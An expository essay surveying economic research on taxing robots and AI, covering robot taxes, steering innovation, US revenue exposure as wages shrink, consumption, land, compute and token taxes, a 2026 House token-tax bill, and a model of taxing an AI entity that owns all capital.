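In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer $100. The routine worker earns $40,000 in 2,000 hours, and the engineer can earn it in 400. If the government supports people on that income too generously, engineers will work less and claim the support. Now suppose a robot tax changes the two wages to $21 and $98. An engineer would then have to work 429 hours to match a full-time routine worker's income. The support becomes a little less tempting to engineers, so the government can be more generous to routine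 workers.

In a simulation of the United States, the best robot tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the one after and zero from then on. The tax protects people who chose routine jobs before automation and can't switch, so it ends when they retire. Younger people can still choose, and generous support for routine workers would discourage them from learning other skills. A later government would be tempted to bring the tax back for whoever was stuck in routine work by then, and young people who expected this would have less reason to train for other jobs.

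This timetable assumes that young people can train for work that machines make more valuable. If AI takes over that work as well, the problem won't end when one generation of workers retires.

Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate a robot tax from evidence on how robots have changed wages at different income levels, without modelling how robots and people divide up tasks. They arrive at a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that one study they drew on found that an extra robot per 1,000 US workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent between 1990 and 2007. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

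The best tax may even fall as automation spreads. Costinot and Werning show this in an example where cheaper machines keep increasing inequality and the government cares only about the worst-off. The tax depends on how much one more robot widens the wage gap, and that effect can shrink once companies have many robots. Their figures come from industrial robots, however, so they offer little guidance on how large a tax on AI should be.

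### Workers who can't borrow

Even a government that doesn't care about equality may have a reason to slow automation. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises her pay by $11,000 next year, once she has moved to a better job. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the gain is worth more than the loss, and she would accept both if she could borrow. Without savings or a willing lender, she may fall behind on her rent, so she would prefer automation to come later. Her employer uses the market interest rate to compare present and future profits, and ignores her shortage of cash. Unlike the harm in the layoff model, this harm doesn't depend on companies losing sales.

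Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, estimate the right tax on automation for an economy like that of the United States. It starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20 per cent.

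A wage supplement worth an average of about $20,000 each over time would help displaced workers as much as the tax does. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost far more than the United States budgeted for its existing program for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. A government that could get enough money to displaced workers when they needed it would not need the tax for this purpose.

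The argument also applies only to workers whose pay will recover. Workers whose pay has fallen permanently have no higher future income to borrow against. They need redistribution, and delaying automation can only postpone their loss.

### When AI lowers the pay of office workers

Earlier machines mostly replaced routine workers, but AI can also lower the wages of better-paid people who work with information. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that the best policy may therefore switch from subsidising AI to taxing it. Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour and a plumber earns $30. If AI reduces the accountant's wage to $40, the gap narrows, and the government should subsidise AI. If her wage falls to $25, she earns less than the plumber, and more AI widens the gap. The government should then tax AI and subsidise manual work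 and traditional machinery.

In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI becomes worth taxing when manual workers would be tempted to work less and settle for a cognitive worker's income, as the engineer was with routine workers. They describe this turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but nobody in their equations can change type. The model gives the direction of the policy but no tax rate, and adding a basic income doesn't change the direction.

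Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, would tax the workers who gain from AI rather than AI itself. In their model, the pay of people who build AI rises faster than the economy grows, while the pay of people whom AI can replace falls. The pay of others, such as doctors and teachers, keeps pace with growth. Taxing the AI builders can protect the replaced workers without slowing AI. If the aim is only to maintain replaced workers' old level of consumption, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the builders' incomes outgrow the cost of compensating them. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

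This works because people in the model work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them, and because the government can tax an AI engineer differently from a doctor with the same income. Real governments can't tax the two differently, which is why Diamond and Mirrlees's rule can fail.

### Choosing what to invent

A government can also try to influence which machines people invent. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, start from the extreme case in which it can't redistribute income at all. In simplified form, the right subsidy for an invention is

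*s = Σ Δyᵢ (vᵢ − 1)*,

where *Δyᵢ* is the change in group *i*'s income and *vᵢ* is the value of an extra dollar to that group relative to the average. If *s* is negative, it is a tax. Suppose a new tool would raise cleaners' total pay by $10 million and lower surgeons' by $12 million. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times the average to a cleaner and half the average to a surgeon, the subsidy should be $5 million plus $6 million, or $11 million. No company would develop the tool without help, because it reduces total income by $2 million. Society still benefits, because the cleaners' gain counts for $15 million and the surgeons' loss for $6 million.

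Costinot and Werning find no such reason to interfere with invention. In their model, the government can tax the use of new machines and run a good income tax, so it can let inventors pursue whatever is most productive. The disagreement is about how well governments can redistribute. In the later version of the steering paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient.

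One example in the 2021 paper concerns the share of tasks that companies automate. The table applies its formula to an economy where automating 40 per cent of tasks gives the highest output. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

Reducing automation from 40 to 30 per cent gives workers 80 cents for every dollar that owners lose. Reducing it further, to 20 per cent, gives them only 41 cents. If taxes and transfers could give workers 60 cents of each dollar taken from owners, the government should steer technology to about 30 per cent automation and use transfers for any further redistribution.

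It can be hard to tell which inventions help workers. Suppose an app lets each taxi driver make twice as many trips. If lower fares attract only 50 per cent more trips, the city needs a quarter fewer drivers, even though the app makes every driver more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened with ride-hailing. If demand had more than doubled, drivers as a group would have gained.

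Steering can sometimes raise output as well as wages, because a company may choose a less productive method that makes workers easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that standardised fast-food work may be an example. There are other remedies besides subsidies. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests giving workers a say in their employers' choice of technology and judging publicly funded research partly by its likely effect on jobs.

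### How the United States taxes workers and machines

US taxes already steer technology, mostly away from helping workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that labour faced an effective tax of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s, and to 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

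Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 and taxes add $30, so she costs her employer $100. A machine could do the job for $90 plus $2 in tax. The employer saves $8 by choosing the machine, but society uses $90 worth of resources instead of $70. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", because it displaces a worker for very little gain in productivity.

They calculate that the best rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Switching to these would raise employment by 4 per cent, though the gain in well-being would be equivalent to only a 0.38 per cent rise in consumption. A separate tax on automation would then be unnecessary, as Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem implies. If the existing rates can't change, an automation tax of about 10 per cent would raise employment by 1.1 per cent. The tax would bring the cost of the machine in the example to $101,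 so the employer would keep the worker.

An automation tax of 12.9 per cent, combined with a slightly lower tax on capital in general, would raise employment further, by 1.6 per cent. Companies would automate fewer borderline tasks but use more equipment where machines are clearly better.

These results conflict with the standard advice to leave the normal return on capital untaxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people don't cut their saving much when governments tax capital, and that the government balances its budget every year. If people cut their saving much more than that, a low tax on machines could be right.

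Congress has since moved further from their recommendations. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but this allowance began to shrink in 2023. A law passed in July 2025 restored it permanently, including for servers and AI chips. The law also lets companies deduct US software development costs immediately instead of over five years. As with the cash-flow tax on rents, an immediate deduction removes the company tax on a normal return. A company that borrows can often deduct the interest as well, which can turn the tax into a subsidy. For workers, the law added temporary income-tax deductions for tips and overtime but didn't cut payroll taxes. The gap between taxes on labor and capital is probably at least as wide as it was after 2017.

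A few governments have moved the other way. South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles.

### Do companies and inventors respond?

Companies buy more equipment when taxes on it fall. In the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, investment typically rises by 0.5 to 1 per cent when the share of returns that a company keeps after tax rises by 1 per cent. A tax cut from 20 to 5 per cent raises that share by 19 per cent, which would imply 9 to 19 per cent more investment. But the studies compare companies that face different taxes, and a tax cut for everyone could have a smaller effect if it drove up the price of machines.

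Buying more equipment doesn't necessarily lead companies to employ fewer people. Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato compared US counties where companies gained more from faster tax deductions for equipment with counties where they gained less. Where companies gained more, investment was 3.3 per cent higher and employment 2 per cent higher, while wages didn't change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties. Ordinary equipment includes delivery vans, which need drivers, so the result may not hold for AI. Still, it suggests that a tax on all equipment could reduce employment, which is a reason to tax borderline automation instead.

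Inventors respond to prices too, though more slowly. David Popp studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increased energy-related patenting by about 3.5 per cent, with around half of the effect coming within five years. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that carmakers facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less conventional engine technology. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues found that machinery makers patented more automation technology when low-skilled workers' wages rose. Lower taxes on labour might therefore slow the invention of machines that replace people, but these studies don't prove that such tax cuts would speed up the invention of tools that help people.

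Whether a temporary push toward technology that helps workers would be enough depends on how easily knowledge spreads from one technology to another. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) models the shift to clean energy. In the model, clean technology can catch up without massive intervention if it can build on knowledge from fossil-fuel technology. AI tools that assist workers already share much of their technology with tools that replace workers, so the assistive tools should catch up easily.

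But this also makes it easy to turn a system that assists workers into one that replaces them. A system that drafts letters for a clerk to check may, after an upgrade, send them without her review. A tax official who sees a company buy the system can't tell whether the company will use it to help the clerk or to replace her.

### When machines do everything more cheaply

Steering becomes more expensive as machines improve. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine can do her job for $15, a subsidy of $5 an hour will keep her employed. If the machine's cost falls to $1 an hour, the subsidy has to rise to $19 an hour, which is $38,000 a year for a full-time job that pays $40,000. The government could instead give her the $38,000 directly and let the machine do the job. Neither the government nor the employer would pay more, and she would not have to work.

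Korinek and Stiglitz's 2026 paper finds that the benefits of steering grow as technology makes labour less valuable, then shrink once technology passes a critical point, after which the best policy relies more on redistribution. The 2021 formula shows how high the cost of steering can become. Suppose the economy in the table changes so that automating 90 per cent of tasks gives the highest output, still $100 billion, of which workers receive $10 billion. Preserving workers' old 60 per cent share would mean automating only 40 per cent of tasks. Output would fall to $47 billion, with $28 billion for workers and $19 billion for owners. With full output, transfers could give workers the same $28 billion and leave owners with $35 billion, even if two-thirds of the money taken from owners were wasted.

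Rebelo and colleagues similarly find that, in a version of their model where everyone receives an equal payment from the government, taxing robots is worthwhile only while automation is partial.

Korinek and Stiglitz see another reason to steer technology as wages matter less, which is to make jobs more satisfying. Work can provide friends, status and a sense of purpose as well as income. Suppose one warehouse system lets staff plan their own day, while another dictates every step and is 1 per cent more productive. A company that looks only at output will choose the second. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that the better the government meets people's material needs, for example with a basic income, the more weight it should give to how satisfying their jobs are. They go too far in concluding that markets ignore job satisfaction completely, because they assume that people work the same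 amount whatever the job is like. Employers often have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs, though that pressure would weaken as companies came to need fewer workers.

This doesn't mean that governments should preserve jobs indefinitely. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work when it benefits other people, such as by making politics more stable, or when people underestimate how much they would miss working. They suspect that in the long run society would do better to find other ways of providing these benefits.

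## What can governments tax as wages shrink?

Governments would need money to support people whose work no longer pays, but they now raise most of their revenue by taxing work. Labour taxes bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND. Brookings puts the figure at about three-quarters. The report behind the RAND brief, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), gives 84 per cent for individual and payroll taxes together, but that includes income tax on dividends and capital gains.

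### How exposed is the US budget?

Wenger estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work. Highly paid people such as lawyers, analysts and software developers would be hit hardest, and they pay a large part of the income tax. RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or little more than their costs.

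Suppose a company replaces a lawyer who earns $200,000 with AI that costs almost nothing to run. If one supplier controls the AI, it can charge nearly $200,000, so most of the lost salary becomes profit. Corporate tax at 21 per cent brings in about $42,000 of that. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, so the government loses about half its revenue from this job. If many suppliers compete, the price of the legal work falls towards zero, which leaves neither a salary nor a profit to tax. Clients gain, but if prices fall across the economy, the government's receipts shrink while its debts stay fixed in dollars. New jobs would help, but Price and Suresh expect a shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay.

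Economic growth can offset the revenue lost when income moves from labour to capital. Suppose labour and capital each receive half of national income, and governments take 34 per cent of labour's half and 16 per cent of capital's, or 25 per cent in all, about the US figure today. If ten points of income move from labour to capital, they collect 23.2 per cent, so an economy 8 per cent larger would bring in as much as before. Two economists at Yale's Budget Lab expect growth to more than make up for the loss in the near term. In their rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue is up to $216 billion higher by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). One of them, John Iselin, told Axios in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that the government would still be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" unless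 it changed how it taxes capital income.

Faster growth also helps the budget less than it seems to. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that an extra half-point of annual productivity growth would leave federal debt after 30 years 39 points of GDP below the 175 per cent now projected. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 of those points. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. If voters want pensions and public services to keep up with the rest of the economy, much of the improvement will disappear. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, think an exceptional productivity boom could cut the deficit by 5 per cent of GDP by 2036, but that side effects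 such as longer lives could cancel more than half the gain.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) thinks the worry that AI will erode the tax base is overstated. It argues that this would happen only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and for many years, which it considers unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations. That forecast is reasonable if AI does only some tasks, but it fails if AI can do the new jobs too.

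### The most a wage tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a government could get from wages if it chose the tax rate that raised the most money. Let *α* be the capital share of income, so that the labour share is 1 − *α*. Let *ε* measure how people respond to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, people work about 5 per cent less when the share of pay they keep falls by 10 per cent. A higher rate *τ* takes more of each dollar earned, but people then earn fewer dollars. Wages rise a little as labour becomes scarcer, which softens the loss. With capital held fixed, revenue is proportional to

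*τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))*.

It peaks when *τ* equals 1/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)). The most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is therefore

*(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*.

The table uses an *ε* of 0.5.

| Capital share | Rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

No sensible government would tax wages this heavily. In the first row, the tax makes output more than a third smaller than it would be with no wage tax, so the 46 per cent is a share of a much smaller economy. The formula is more useful for showing when wage taxes could no longer fund government. If the labour share fell from about half, where it is now, to below about 29 per cent, the most a wage tax could raise would drop below 25 per cent of output, which is roughly what US governments now collect from all taxes.

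Wage taxes could still raise a lot of money if the economy grew enough as the labour share shrank. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell to 5 per cent, a wage tax could raise almost half of today's output, about twice what all US taxes raise now. That could pay for today's public services and pensions, but it would still leave people without capital with far lower living standards than people who own it. Korinek and Lockwood note that standard social welfare functions give a lot of weight to such gaps.

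### Taxing what people spend

A tax on consumption applies whether the money comes from wages, dividends or savings. Most rich countries already have one, called value-added tax (VAT). Suppose an AI company sells $100 worth of planning software to a travel agent, who sells a family a $500 holiday, and VAT is 20 per cent. The AI company adds $20 to the agent's bill and passes it to the government. The agent adds $100 to the family's bill, subtracts the $20 it already paid, and sends the government the remaining $80. The government gets $100 in total, which is 20 per cent of the holiday's price before tax. Because the agent can subtract the VAT it paid on the software, the tax gives it no reason to avoid buying it. The United States has state sales taxes but no federal VAT.

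Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue in a post-labour economy, because these taxes take money from the owners of capital without discouraging saving. Suppose Clara has $1 million and can earn 5 per cent a year. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, she can buy $800,000 worth of goods now or $840,000 worth next year. The tax cuts what she can buy by a fifth, but waiting a year still gets her 5 per cent more. With a 40 per cent tax on her returns instead, she could buy $1 million worth now or $1.03 million worth next year, so her reward for waiting would fall to 3 per cent.

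In general, a consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on wages and on the wealth people already have, provided the rate is steady. If Clara expected the rate to double to 50 per cent next year, she would spend now, because waiting would reduce what she could buy from $800,000 to $700,000.

Once nobody works for pay, a tax on spending can't discourage work either, and a government could redistribute on a huge scale. Suppose Dora's capital pays for $900,000 worth of goods a year and Eli's for $100,000. The government taxes spending at 100 per cent and gives each of them half the proceeds. It collects $1 million, so Dora has $1.4 million to spend and Eli $600,000. The tax has doubled prices, so they consume goods worth $700,000 and $300,000 before tax. At a rate of 400 per cent, they would consume $580,000 and $420,000. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government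 can bring the two as close to equality as it likes by raising the rate, without any loss to the economy.

Real economies would lose a lot of revenue to evasion if they taxed consumption at very high rates. At 400 per cent, a shopkeeper who sold goods off the books could charge a fifth of the legal price. But much lower rates would be enough for most purposes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could replace every existing US tax, though that is still well above Hungary's 27 per cent, the highest standard VAT rate in the EU.

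The levy on existing wealth is also less fair than it looks. A pensioner who saved $200,000 from wages after paying income tax would lose $40,000 of purchasing power to a new 25 per cent consumption tax. An equal payment to everyone would offset some of this loss for small savers. But a very rich owner who spends only a small fraction of her fortune would pay little for now. In an AI-held economy, a consumption tax would not reach most of the output.

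### One rate or many?

Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1976 paper gave the standard argument for raising money from high earners by taxing their earnings rather than by taxing yachts more heavily than bread. High earners work partly to afford yachts, so a yacht tax discourages work much as an income tax does. It also pushes people who would have bought a yacht towards something they want less, which an income tax avoids. The argument requires that people's choice between yachts and other goods does not depend on how many hours they work, which is roughly true of most goods.

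In a post-labour economy, people's wealth no longer comes from their earnings, and governments no longer keep tax rates down for fear of discouraging work. As rates rise, the other economic losses from taxation grow with roughly the square of the rate, so tripling a rate from 20 to 60 per cent makes them about nine times as large.

Korinek and Lockwood give the example of someone whose dishwasher costs $2 a load, while washing by hand takes 50 cents' worth of soap and time that she values at $2. She uses the machine. A 100 per cent tax on all goods raises the cost to $4 by machine and $3 by hand, so she washes by hand and wastes 50 cents. A higher tax on washing-up liquid would reduce this waste. Similarly, if builders often take cash to avoid tax, the government could tax tiles and paint more heavily.

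Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School doubts that such refinements would be worth the trouble. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he argues that if AI makes society very rich, fairly low rates will raise enough money, and small distortions won't matter much. He is probably right if output grows enormously and the government only wants to fund services. But a government that wanted to bring Dora and Eli close together would need high rates, which would make the refinements valuable.

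### When capital income is worth taxing

Korinek and Lockwood would not tax the normal return on capital if a government could tax spending as heavily as it liked. But if evasion, administration or politics limited that rate, they would add a tax on capital income, because a small one does almost no harm. A 2 per cent tax raises about twice as much as a 1 per cent tax and does about four times the damage, so the first few percentage points redistribute a good deal while doing very little damage. The best rate is higher if officials can't separate normal returns from rents, because part of the tax then falls on rents, which it can't discourage.

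The case for exempting capital income also depends on the model's assumptions that everyone can borrow and that nobody's earning power changes with age. A young worker with no savings and no access to credit gains nothing when the government stops taxing capital income, but pays more in the shops.

Some economists, including Diamond and Saez, would tax capital income without waiting for wages to disappear, and estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues support this. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) includes stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among its options for Congress. Price and Suresh recommend shifting from labour taxes to corporate and excise taxes. The US clearly has room to tax capital more. A founder whose shares rise by $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain until she sells, and if she dies first, her heirs never owe income tax on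 it.

Weinzierl thinks taxes also help make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, a benefit that efficiency calculations leave out. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and profits despite the standard advice against it, and he suspects citizens would insist on these taxes even more if a few owners of AI became vastly rich. He also sees less need for new tax mechanisms than Korinek and Lockwood do. VAT is already routine, and because Americans can deduct many kinds of saving, their income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households. He would put more effort into helping displaced workers, and would rather subsidise meaningful work than rely on a basic income.

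In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah suggests that raising corporate tax may be the simplest way to recover lost revenue. Because US companies can deduct the cost of equipment immediately, a higher rate would fall mainly on economic rents, but it would also increase the subsidy for equipment bought with borrowed money. Raising the rate would therefore work better if Congress also ended the deduction for interest.

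### Land and monopoly profits

A tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Suppose a plot earns $50,000 a year in rent and investors want a 5 per cent return, so it sells for $1 million. If the government takes half the rent every year, the price falls to $500,000. The present owner bears the whole loss, and the next buyer still earns 5 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood would treat other fixed resources, such as satellite orbits, the same way. They are more cautious about the rare earths used in computing hardware. The known deposits are fixed, but a heavy tax could stop companies looking for new ones.

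Governments raise less from such taxes than theory recommends, because officials find it hard to value land separately from the buildings on it and owners resist. Capital is usually estimated to receive only about a third of income today. At that level, sorting capital income into land rents, returns on machines and monopoly profits isn't worth much effort, but it becomes more worthwhile as capital's share grows.

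Data centres already bring in property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025 partly because of them, according to a Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026). Data centre owners pay this tax, which contradicts the tax scholar Bogenschneider's claim to Transformer that only humans pay property and sales taxes. However, much of the tax falls on buildings and equipment, which a county can drive away by taxing them, rather than on land.

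Monopoly profits could become a much larger source of revenue if a few companies controlled AI. A windfall tax could apply once returns passed a set level, though officials would have to avoid mistaking the returns on a lucky investment for monopoly profits. Governments could also break up the monopoly. Prices would then fall for customers, and the profits would disappear along with the revenue from taxing them. This outcome is RAND's low-cost scenario, and it suggests relying on taxes that don't depend on monopoly profits. A consumption tax, for example, takes the same fraction of what people buy whether AI is expensive or cheap.

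### Compute and robots

In a post-labour economy, Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax the services that machines provide to households than the machines themselves. A family would pay this tax on robotic cleaning, but a factory would not pay it on its robots. Korinek and Lockwood would use taxes on robots and compute only as a secondary source of revenue, because those taxes discourage people from building the machines that produce everything else.

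A compute tax could charge for each calculation a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues accept that this would be easier for governments to check than a token tax. But if engineers halved the calculations needed to write the same website, the tax would halve too, even if the AI replaced as much human work as before. The revenue would also go to the country with the data centre rather than the one where people used the AI.

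### The case for a token tax

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what customers pay for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit. Small AI companies would be exempt, and the tax could wait until AI profits became very large.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, which would exempt chatbots that one business sells to another. The exemption makes the tax efficient but defeats one of its purposes. Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage companies get from replacing people, yet a bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would owe no token tax on that AI. The remaining tax is close to the VAT that many countries already charge on chatbots.

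Other proposals would tax business use too. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10 per cent surcharge, roughly equal to what employers pay in payroll tax. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he proposes holding the money for displaced workers until Congress decides how to spend it. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a fixed charge of under 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today.

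The AI Daily Brief summarises Dave Friedman's detailed reply to Cuban's version. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less common languages. Friedman also says that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a 50-cent tax adds 5 per cent. After a 200-fold fall they cost 5 cents, and the same tax is ten times the price.

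A percentage tax avoids most of these problems because it depends on what users spend rather than how many tokens they use. Its revenue also holds up if people respond to lower prices by using more AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, a much slower decline than Friedman's, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

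Foreign suppliers are harder to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) relays the objection that a tax on domestic providers effectively subsidises foreign ones. Governments could instead tax every sale to a local customer, as they do with VAT, but they would still miss companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. In Wossnig's model of a country that imports its AI, token and compute taxes also largely miss the profits that foreign owners take out of the country as licence fees.

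### A token tax in Congress

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two fellow Democrats introduced a token tax, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), in the US House, where it went to two committees. AI companies would pay the larger of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens and 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). For example, a company might sell $8 billion worth of AI services and also give AI away inside other products, bringing the total value of its tokens to $15 billion. It would pay $300 million, which is 2 per cent of the value of its tokens, because 3 per cent of its revenue would be only $240 million.

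The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. The unemployment measure would also count people who have given up looking for work, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The proceeds would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. A company that ran a freely downloadable model itself would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Officials would find it hard to show that a company had done this if it had grown without hiring or laying off workers.

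In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. Some economists would prefer a higher corporate tax because it doesn't discourage companies from using AI. Casar replied that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while AI use would grow as unemployment grew. The tax would also raise money from AI companies that had yet to make a profit.

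The bill would raise little at first. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that taxing it at 100 per cent would not cover the federal deficit. Three per cent of that sum is $42 billion, and the bill would raise less because much AI spending goes on chips and buildings.

Rising AI use would not close the gap, because AI bills can be far smaller than the wages they replace. Suppose an employee costs a company $90,000 a year. Wossnig notes that about a third of labour costs in rich countries goes in tax, which here is $30,000. If AI does the job for $9,000, a 3 per cent tax on that spending raises $270 and Weinberg's surcharge raises $900. Recovering the full $30,000 would require a rate of 333 per cent. If the company keeps the $81,000 it saves, corporate tax at 21 per cent raises about $17,000. If competition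 forces it to pass the saving on through lower prices, corporate tax raises nothing from the saving, but a general consumption tax still applies when customers spend the money on something else.

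## What if AI systems keep and reinvest what they produce?

If AI systems keep and reinvest what they produce, taxes on wages and consumption would raise almost nothing, because they depend on people earning wages and spending money. Korinek and Lockwood work out how a government could still support people in such an economy.

Today, reinvested profits often help workers. A haulage firm that buys a second lorry needs a second driver. Once machines do all the work, reinvestment no longer raises anyone's wages.

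### A yearly harvest

In the model, one AI entity owns all the capital, and people live entirely on what the government takes from it. Suppose the entity starts with $100,000 of capital for each person. A year later it has $125,000, including new output and old capital that is still usable. It spends 4 per cent of this, or $5,000, on its own goals. This spending does nothing for people, and the government can't tax it. The government takes 4 per cent of the remaining $120,000 and gives each person $4,800. The other $115,200 becomes next year's capital.

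In general, if the entity starts with capital *K*, people receive

*τγAK*

and the entity starts the next year with *(1 − τ)γAK*. Here *τ* is the tax rate, *A* is what a dollar of capital becomes within a year ($1.25 in the example), and *γ* is the fraction that the entity does not spend on itself (0.96).

Korinek and Lockwood call this a harvesting problem. A forester who cuts more timber this year has more to sell but leaves fewer trees to grow for later.

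### Why patience sets the rate

The best rate depends on *β*, which measures how much people value next year compared with this year. We again assume that well-being follows percentage changes in consumption, as in the example of Ana and Ben. If *β* is 0.96, a 1 per cent rise in consumption next year is worth 96 per cent as much as the same rise now.

Suppose the government raises the rate from 4 to 4.04 per cent. People immediately consume 1 per cent more. But the entity now keeps 95.96 per cent of its resources instead of 96, so each year its capital falls about 0.04 per cent further below what it would have been. After 24 years the loss reaches 1 per cent, cancelling the gain, and from then on people are worse off. When *β* is 0.96, the average future year, weighted by how much people care about it, is also 24 years away. The early gains and later losses therefore balance, and changing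 the rate doesn't help.

At a lower starting rate, the losses would take longer to catch up, so a rise would be worthwhile. At a higher one, they would catch up sooner. In general they catch up after *(1 − τ)/τ* years, and the average year that people care about is *β/(1 − β)* years away. The two are equal when

*τ = 1 − β*.

This rate does not depend on how productive the capital is or how much the entity spends on itself. A more patient society, with a *β* of 0.99, would take only 1 per cent.

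The best tax rate changes if extra income loses its value faster. Suppose doubling people's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was, instead of a half. People who expect to be much richer later should then take more now. With the same *β* and capital that grows by 20 per cent a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11 per cent. Faster growth would justify a higher rate in this case. Their formula would give 20 per cent if capital grew by 50 per cent a year.

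The table shows what each person would receive in a year, starting from the same $100,000 of capital.

| Tax rate | First year | 10 years later | 20 years later | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4,800 | $19,800 | $81,300 | $335,000 |
| 11% | $13,200 | $25,500 | $49,200 | $95,000 |
| 25% | $30,000 | $10,500 | $3,600 | $1,300 |

Consumption grows by 15.2 per cent a year at the 4 per cent rate and by 6.8 per cent at the 11 per cent rate, so the lower rate gives people more after about 14 years. At 25 per cent, the government takes more than the capital's growth, so the amount it collects shrinks by a tenth each year.

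Few people in a rich country could live on $4,800 a year. The model doesn't include a minimum amount that people need to live on, so a real government might start with a higher rate and lower it as the capital grew.

### What the tax would have to cover

A 4 per cent rate applies to everything the entity has left, including its old capital, so in the first year it takes 24 per cent of the $20,000 by which the capital would have grown. The 11 per cent rate takes 66 per cent of that growth.

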